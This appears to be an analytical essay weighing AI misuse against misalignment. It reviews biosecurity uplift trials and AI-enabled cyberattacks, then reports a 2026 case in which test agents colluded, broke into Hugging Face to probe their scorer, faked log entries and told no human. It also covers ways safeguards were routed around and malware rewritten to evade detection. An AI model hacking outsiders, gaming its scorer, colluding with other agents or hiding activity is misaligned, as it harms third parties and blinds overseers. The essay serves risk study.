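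They also have to decide how much help is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes conditions for this (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Two of them are that the help must apply to attacks with at least 100 casualties, and that users must succeed in making and deploying the weapon with a given frequency, so one lucky success isn't enough. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be 100,000 times larger than an attack with 100 casualties, so a model could meet these conditions without making a catastrophe on that scale much more likely.

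### Plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the best-known early study, in which RAND asked 15 teams of researchers to plan a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Most teams had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

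Experts then scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with AI did worse by an average of 0.22 points, according to AI CERTs. That gap could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear 64% of the time if AI made no difference. DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

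The exercise had 15 teams, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. It also tested models from the summer of 2023, and Mouton warned that later models might close the gap in attackers' knowledge.

OpenAI got a similar result from a larger group, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The company gave 100 people tasks related to creating a biological threat and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy mildly at most, by an amount that could be due to chance. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called the existing research on the subject nascent and often speculative.

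In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models helped people draft hypothetical plans for obtaining biological weapons. Participants had up to two days. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude without its usual safeguards. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that people with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that the expert judges considered important. Partly because of these results, Anthropic added stronger protections that year.

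Better models probably explain much of the change since RAND's exercise, but the trials also differed in other ways. Anthropic switched off the safeguards, whereas some of RAND's teams had to work around refusals. Anthropic was also testing its own product, with its own task and scoring. Producing a plan also doesn't show that someone could carry it out. In a small 2024 laboratory experiment with basic biological procedures, Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had improved anyone's work, according to Último Segundo.

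### The laboratory trial of 2025

The strongest evidence on practical skill comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had been brief or had involved no more than ten people.

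None of the participants had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and stocked the laboratory with irrelevant materials as well as the ones they needed.

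Of the 153 people, 77 could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them, and the results surprised almost all of them. Parry, Williams and colleagues reported the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

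| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Forecast of all 77 people | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to prove it.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a rough doubling in success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. That range includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

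Other results suggest that AI gave a small advantage. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 steps.

Even so, the benefit was much smaller than one would expect from the models' test scores. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants with access to o3 and several similar models rated YouTube as more helpful than any of them. Beginners may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, and some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture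 of their work to a model.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could work only four hours a day for eight weeks and couldn't ask friends for help, limits an attacker wouldn't face. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies might welcome a finding that their products give little help, but the researchers registered their main measure before the work began, which made it difficult to bias the result.

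### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The novices' low success rate could be due to a lack of manual skill, in which case better models might not help much. It could also be due to bad advice from the models, and that barrier will disappear as the advice improves.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before joining them in the laboratory.

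Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right choice, but many had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), whereas the original count implied about 21% (12 of 56).

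If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who noticed bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But finishing the DNA task was the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI group didn't do better than the internet group, which would be expected if bad advice from the models had hindered people there.

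Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026.

Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and they warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. Experienced scientists are well placed to say which skills a project needs, but the virologists' forecasts suggest that they may be poor judges of how quickly a beginner can learn them.

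In another trial, novices with AI models of about the same generation worked on eight sets of biology problems that required only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models were more accurate alone, so the users sometimes made the answers worse. Similar models produced about a fourfold gain on a computer but only a 1.4-fold gain in laboratory work, which suggests that the physical work was at least part of what held people back. That barrier could weaken if laboratories automate more of the work.

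### Skilled users and newer models

Amodei's argument and most of the trials are about people without training. A trained biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to catch a mistake, so AI may help experts reach a dangerous level of capability before untrained people do.

Anthropic has tested whether AI helps people plan mass-casualty attacks. In a trial described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on the tests it has run on a model), biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of their plans was fully workable. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical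 or biological weapons.

A company reported these findings about its own models, and outsiders can't easily check them. The findings also concern well-resourced groups rather than lone amateurs. Such groups already have money and perhaps scientists, so AI would mainly save them time and reduce their errors.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, which was already available. This unusual comparison is a direct way to measure what one more release adds. But the trial was small, covered a single pathogen and produced no statistically significant result, and the developer treats it as only one piece of evidence. The design also can't show whether Kimi K3 had already given novices too much help.

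In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer offer that assurance about its current models, according to quotations in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). The stronger protections Anthropic put on Opus 4 in 2025 are consistent with its assessment of the 2025 models, because they were meant for novices copying known weapons, not for experts doing new research.

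### Who has tried

The same September report described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) gives details of two of them.

In one case, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The user had reached Claude through an outside service that passed any question Claude refused to other, more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the service came back under new identities.

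In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Filters blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's strongest models, so they continued with weaker ones. The work was still at an early stage. It could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, or help someone make one.

Both cases involved people who seemed to know some biology and had a plausible scientific purpose, unlike the disturbed loner in Amodei's essay. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

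The clearest example of an openly malicious request came from Google. Capital FM reports that someone tried to get its AI model, Gemini, to provide a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. This shows that at least one person was willing to ask for such a guide, but not that they could have used it.

Novices may also have sought help without anyone noticing, particularly from open-weight models that no company monitors, so the known cases are a poor measure of how many people have tried. Still, the known cases suggest that the trials, which mostly test novices, may be missing some of the users who matter.

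### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Since no trial can include an actual attack, researchers have to rely on judgement for the remaining steps. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 general forecasters, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

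A yearly chance of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a yearly chance of 1.5% to about 14%. The experts thought AI could turn a remote danger into one too large for governments to ignore. But they were judging the risk from models' test scores, and the Active Site trial later showed that those scores may be a poor predictor of what a novice can do with a model.

Parry and colleagues asked their panel to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the panel learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

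Parry and colleagues then asked the panel to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled the median estimated risk of an outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One reason the estimate didn't rise fivefold may be that the question included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on terrorists' skill. The figures are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the original risk. Their 0.1% would rise to 0.5%, the other 0.2% would stay the same, and the total would be 0.7%.

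The panel didn't expect such a trial result soon. Its median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, which is a reason to think these figures are too low, though the same forecasters' estimates were too high the first time.

These estimates are educated guesses about an unprecedented event, and the experts disagreed widely. In the survey before the trial results, a quarter of the panel put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The medians mainly show that informed people take the danger seriously but don't consider it likely in any given year.

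### Cyberattacks

There is much less doubt that AI helps hackers, because they already use it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for a state had used Claude in a large espionage campaign. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that people chose the strategy and directed the final theft of data, while Claude did much of the rest, exploring networks and deciding what to try next. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

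Guru and colleagues also examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score based on the user's apparent aims and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

The rise may be smaller than it appears, because Anthropic had become better at detecting attackers, selected accounts it knew enough about, and had Claude grade the users' technical skill. Most of these users were also still using AI for preparation. About 69% used it to help build attack tools, but only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in.

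Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that included the biology cases, describes more ambitious operations. Hackers whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They had AI agents test their malware against security software and rewrite any that the software detected. They stole more than 300,000 identity records from one North African government agency.

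Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI to go from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's online systems in about three hours. They also reached systems at an airline that contained tens of millions of passenger records. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's claim that even lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. The cases support Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than the biology trials support the equivalent claim about plagues. But Anthropic has no comparison group. It estimates uplift by judging how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack, and ShinyHunters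 was already carrying out huge thefts before these tools existed. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they can't show what a typical criminal gains.

None of the misuse in the report involved the developer's best models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which someone copied a model's abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute tested AI on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps, and the results give some idea of what stronger models could do. AI completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the improvement is uncertain. If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gain this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

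Progress can still seem sudden because small improvements at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. An AI system that completes a 32-step attack 30% of the time must succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. Raising that rate to about 98.4% doubles the chance of completing the attack to 60%.

Completing a simulation doesn't prove that AI could defeat people defending a real network. The result also shows what a model can do when someone orders it to attack, not whether it would attack without orders. The agents that did so in 2026 are evidence about misalignment.

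### Whether this reaches catastrophic scale

The hackers in these cyberattacks stole secrets, identity records and money. None of the attacks came close to a catastrophe on the scale of a great war or pandemic. Among the ShinyHunters cases, the closest thing to physical sabotage was a claim that the group could change the charging current of electric cars at customers' homes.

Espionage and sabotage often begin with the same kind of break-in, so a group that can steal files from a power company may also be able to damage it. But killing millions of people this way would require cutting off power, water or hospital care over a wide area for a long time, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. An attack that cost $100 billion is easier to imagine and would have met the threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, but it would do far less damage than a great war. The evidence on hacking therefore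 gives much stronger support for ranking misuse first by how soon it could happen than by how much harm it could do.

By contrast, a contagious disease could kill on the necessary scale, but the evidence that AI helps people cause one is indirect. An attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, make a dangerous organism, release it effectively and avoid arrest. The Active Site trial tested part of one stage, with everything provided, and about 95% of the AI group failed. Enikos.gr's September 2026 summary of *New York Times* reporting quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, as saying that chatbots' net effect on today's biological risk is relatively limited. He expects this could change with specialised models that design genetic sequences, some of which can already produce the genomes of viable viruses unknown in nature.

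Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has begun a biological weapons project on its own. Neither misuse nor misalignment has produced a biological attack so far, so the lack of one can't settle which is more dangerous.

A small uplift could still matter if a great many people had access to it. A 1.4-fold improvement would make little difference to one amateur whose chance of success was one in 100,000, but if 10,000 such people tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.14. That number depends far more on how many people try and their original chance of success than on the uplift, and no trial has measured either of those.

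### How Amodei's forecast turned out

In July 2023 Amodei testified that, unless developers added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI would supply all the expertise a biological attacker lacked within two to three years. He was right that models would quickly acquire specialised knowledge. By early 2025 one model was outperforming most virologists on troubleshooting questions, and that year Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education to make a weapon.

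The claim that models would supply everything was premature, at least for the beginning of the period. The Active Site trial, in the summer of 2025, used leading models without safety filters, and they couldn't reliably identify which pieces of DNA novices should use. There is too little public evidence to judge the end of the period, and it consists mainly of Anthropic's own trials and the warnings it attaches to its own models. In June 2026, a month before the period ended, Amodei still placed the biological danger in the near future, so he apparently thought it was coming slightly later than predicted.

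The absence of an attack doesn't show that his forecast was wrong, because he predicted an ability, not its use. He also made an exception for the case in which developers added safeguards, which several did. But this makes the forecast hard to refute, since an attack would have confirmed his warning and he can credit the safeguards for the lack of one. A fairer test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with the best models of July 2026 and their safeguards switched off. His forecast for biology would have been roughly right if most novices succeeded, and wrong if they still failed at about the same rate.

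## AI agents that broke their instructions in 2026, and whose ranking changed

In 2026, AI agents caused some harm that nobody had asked for. The best-known case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By September, Dario Amodei was citing the break-in as a reason to slow AI development, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published an essay admitting some mistakes.

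### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of these investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

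Flaws in the test gave many of these agents impossible tasks. They soon deduced the hidden data without breaking into the practice program. But they had read a description of the test, and their reasoning shows they expected an automatic scorer to reject any answer reached by deduction.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for answers. Either way, the agents were trying to fool a check on how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have handed in what they had and passed.

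The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also taken over part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. This was a small version of the problem Jason Matheny had raised with the Senate in 2023. After a more serious attack, a government could blame the wrong country within five days.

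Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The break-ins dated back to April. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests of hacking ability, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

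### Evidence that the models were misaligned

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was misalignment under the definition used so far. It is harder to tell whether the models had a general tendency to act like this. Stronger barriers around the models would not remove such a tendency.

The August investigation makes it unlikely that the agents had misunderstood their task. That had still seemed possible in July, and Fortune (2026) wrote that they might not even have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues examined the text that the models wrote while working on the problem. They found many passages that described the attack as outside the task, and none that treated it as an intended part. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond its instructions, and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

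These doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent stayed out of the attack because it looked malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher asking for access because it considered the email manipulative, though this agent had probably taken part in the hacking. In the records they scanned, the investigators found three to six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none that did.

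The models' history also suggests that being given hacking tasks was not the only reason they hacked. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, when one left a note asking others for a missing file. In another case, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software obtained the original and handed in a copy. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced it. The agents may therefore have already been in the habit of cheating before the July test.

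The agents also failed together. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some gave up the chance to finish their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. No agent raised the alarm. Yann LeCun had told people who feared dangerous AI that good AI systems would act as the police, but this was a poor test of his idea because the agents were copies of a few similar models. Still, companies often run many copies of one model, and Amodei had warned in January that similar systems might fail at the same time.

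If the tendency is general, stronger barriers will work only until the agents become good enough to get past them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers expected this and doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents.

### Evidence that the tests were unsafe

Much of the case against OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. It had asked its models to hack and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The trouble was therefore concentrated among agents that had no legitimate way to succeed and that OpenAI had given no good way to stop.

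Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security problem didn't know how much this mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which accidentally erased the messages, and approved new tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were leaving messages again.

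According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, most security specialists see the incident as a company's failure to take basic precautions and don't think the attack shows that AI has reached a new level of hacking ability. Kapoor and Narayanan add that known methods of control would have prevented it.

Several critics objected to the language people used about the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a popular account in which agent "civilizations" rose and fell and some agents sacrificed themselves for their comrades. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, replied that there was no evidence of emotion in the agents' behaviour, and that the story distracted from the people at OpenAI who had failed. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate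 Accountability*, similarly warned that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than managers' decisions may end up building the company's legal defence for it.

Misalignment doesn't require feelings, so the agents could be misaligned even though the critics are right that their words aren't evidence of feelings. The system in the video game that went to the wrong place for its coin presumably felt nothing, but its goal still differed from the one its developers intended. Misalignment also doesn't excuse anyone. If a factory's boiler is faulty and its managers ignore the warnings, the fault is real and the managers are still to blame for the explosion.

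Poor security explains how the agents got out, but some account of what training had taught them is needed to explain why they attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. Both causes seem to have been necessary. In Bengio and colleagues' terms for loss of control, the agents had some of the ability and some of the tendency, and OpenAI's mistakes gave them the access. Control was weak for a time but not lost, since Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI ended the tests.

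The July investigation doesn't show what the same models do when they have normal safeguards and tasks they can complete. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The cases at Anthropic and the British institute don't show this either, because they also came from hacking tests. About two months after the break-in became public, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

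### What the incidents do to the ranking

Under either explanation, the break-in wasn't misuse, because nobody wanted it. It therefore weakens the argument that misuse ranks first because it comes sooner, at least for hacking. Agents were breaking into companies without being told to less than a year after Anthropic disclosed that suspected state hackers had used Claude for espionage. The incidents don't affect the argument as it applies to biological weapons.

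The incident also gives security analysts some of the evidence they lacked. Analysts who multiply intent by capability could once put an AI system's intent at zero because nobody had seen one attack an outsider unprompted. It is hard to say what number should replace zero, since neither of the available attack rates is an estimate of the chance that an AI system would try to kill anyone. The rate was above 90% among agents that had already spent hours on the message board, where they were surrounded by others that were already cheating. It was far lower among all the agents OpenAI launched (if there were 20,000 of them, 700 attackers would be 3.5%), but that group includes agents that had solvable tasks and never came across the board.

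The incidents are weakest as evidence of how much harm misalignment could do. The Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anyone who thinks misuse would kill more people than misalignment can accept everything in the investigators' report without changing their mind. To change it, they would need a reason to believe that a later incident would be much worse, and Amodei offered such a reason in September.

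### Amodei and the case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He thought this had greatly sped up progress since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. Bioterrorism, which had dominated his warnings in 2023, appears in the opening pages only in a list of risks he had written about before.

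He accepts that the break-in hurt nobody and cost little, but argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. After that, the possible damage would keep growing.

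Damage on that scale would still fall well short of a major war or a pandemic. The argument also assumes that agents stay equally misaligned as they become more capable. That assumption may be too gloomy, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now working hard on the problem, or too hopeful, because more capable agents may learn to hide their misalignment. The forecast is for some time between March and September 2027. Like his forecast about biology, it concerns an ability, not its use.

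In January 2026 he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology untenable, but in September he argued that researchers could use an extra year or two with current models to reduce the danger greatly. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. A slowdown would also give hospitals and governments time to prepare for terrorists and hackers, he said, but he stressed work on alignment.

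At the end of November, Amodei turned the argument into proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He discusses misuse and loss of control in consecutive sentences and treats both as dangers that careful developers can make very small.

| | Testimony, July 2023 | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Part 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger he stresses | Biological attacks within two to three years | AI that builds AI, and agents like those at Hugging Face | Misuse and loss of control together |
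| What outsiders should check | Misuse first, and perhaps whether a system could escape control | Safety practices, and the alignment of models and their training | Biology, cybersecurity and loss of control |
| Speed of development | Strict standards might slow it, which might be necessary | Companies should slow down, with governments' help | A legal wait before a new model helps build the next |

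The legal wait would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic planned to start with a 14-day wait of its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped releasing new leading models until it was better at detecting misuse.

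Amodei's ranking has changed on policy. He put misuse first in 2023, but in September 2026 he based most of his case for acting on misalignment. By November he gave the two roughly equal weight. He hasn't written that misalignment is the greater danger, and nothing in the November essay suggests that he has stopped worrying about terrorists.

The break-in explains only part of this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that a month before it happened, he was already asking for compulsory tests for loss of control and warning that "serious AI autonomy risks" might be close. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had also begun to explore a coordinated slowdown because of AI self-improvement. The urgency seems new after July, as does the claim that companies should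 slow down now. He has said no safety incident caused Anthropic's own delay.

Critics doubted the facts, the motive and the remedy. A professor quoted by Scientific American accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" over self-improvement. Another expert wasn't very concerned by the evidence, which was largely that AI now writes more of Anthropic's code. Self-improvement is the first of Amodei's two reasons. If progress isn't speeding up, agents may take much longer than a year to become as dangerous as he fears, and companies would have more time to correct them at the present pace.

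Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Hot Air, argued that the outside evaluators he wanted would come from organisations with close ties to the company and its founders.

A rule that slows every company does benefit the leader. But Amodei gave more weight to misalignment, which is the more awkward danger for an AI company to discuss. The delay also put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker noted that Google had released four leading models since mid-October. The suspicion of self-interest is more reasonable about the proposed law than about the delay, which Anthropic's rivals didn't have to share.

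People more worried than Amodei thought his plan was too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei never explains why he believes a careful company can build such systems safely. He also expects companies to find ways around a duty to assess their own risks, and writes that evaluators haven't received all the access the laboratories promised them. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build it first, so his fear of misuse still limits how far he will go to prevent misalignment.

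### Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, as Karpf noted. The Indian Express described the three men as converging on a slowdown, although they had often disagreed about regulation. OpenAI warned that development couldn't responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

The surveys of researchers showed that wanting a slowdown doesn't reveal which danger someone thinks is greater. OpenAI's report on the break-in is more informative. In it, the company blamed misaligned behaviour, named training as one of the causes, and called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. It promised stricter requirements for alignment, more isolated tests, much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning, and slower development when its safeguards fall behind.

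This is a clear change of emphasis, and the break-in explains much of it, since OpenAI presents the new measures as a response. OpenAI also cites how capable its next model, Astra, was going to be. But neither the report nor Altman's statement supporting Amodei compares misalignment with terrorism or with attacks that people order, so Altman can't count as someone who changed his ranking.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

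Narayanan and Kapoor's position was the hardest to reconcile with the escape of the agents at OpenAI. In 2025 they had argued that ordinary engineering would keep AI under control and that the risks came mainly from deployment, when organisations put AI to use, but these agents escaped before anyone had deployed them.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their essay of 14 September that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

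They still regard the incidents as "primarily a security story". They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each. They think hacking has become urgent because agents can do all of it on their own. They want similar investment against biological risks and military AI, a subject they had set aside in 2025. They think extra money will achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, although they now call control an unsolved problem that will get harder as agents improve.

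They see reason for optimism because trouble has appeared early. People noticed the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. If AI abilities grow gradually, society should get more warnings like this one and have time to respond.

The incident did give an early warning, but the agents' clumsiness shows little about how well they would have hidden from people if they had tried. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering their own records, and that about 7% of the records contained some faked entries, all of them small tests. The deception was aimed at an automatic scorer, and the agents rarely wrote about hiding from people. OpenAI's security staff also didn't notice the unusual activity that led them to the attack until 19 July,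 more than a week after it began.

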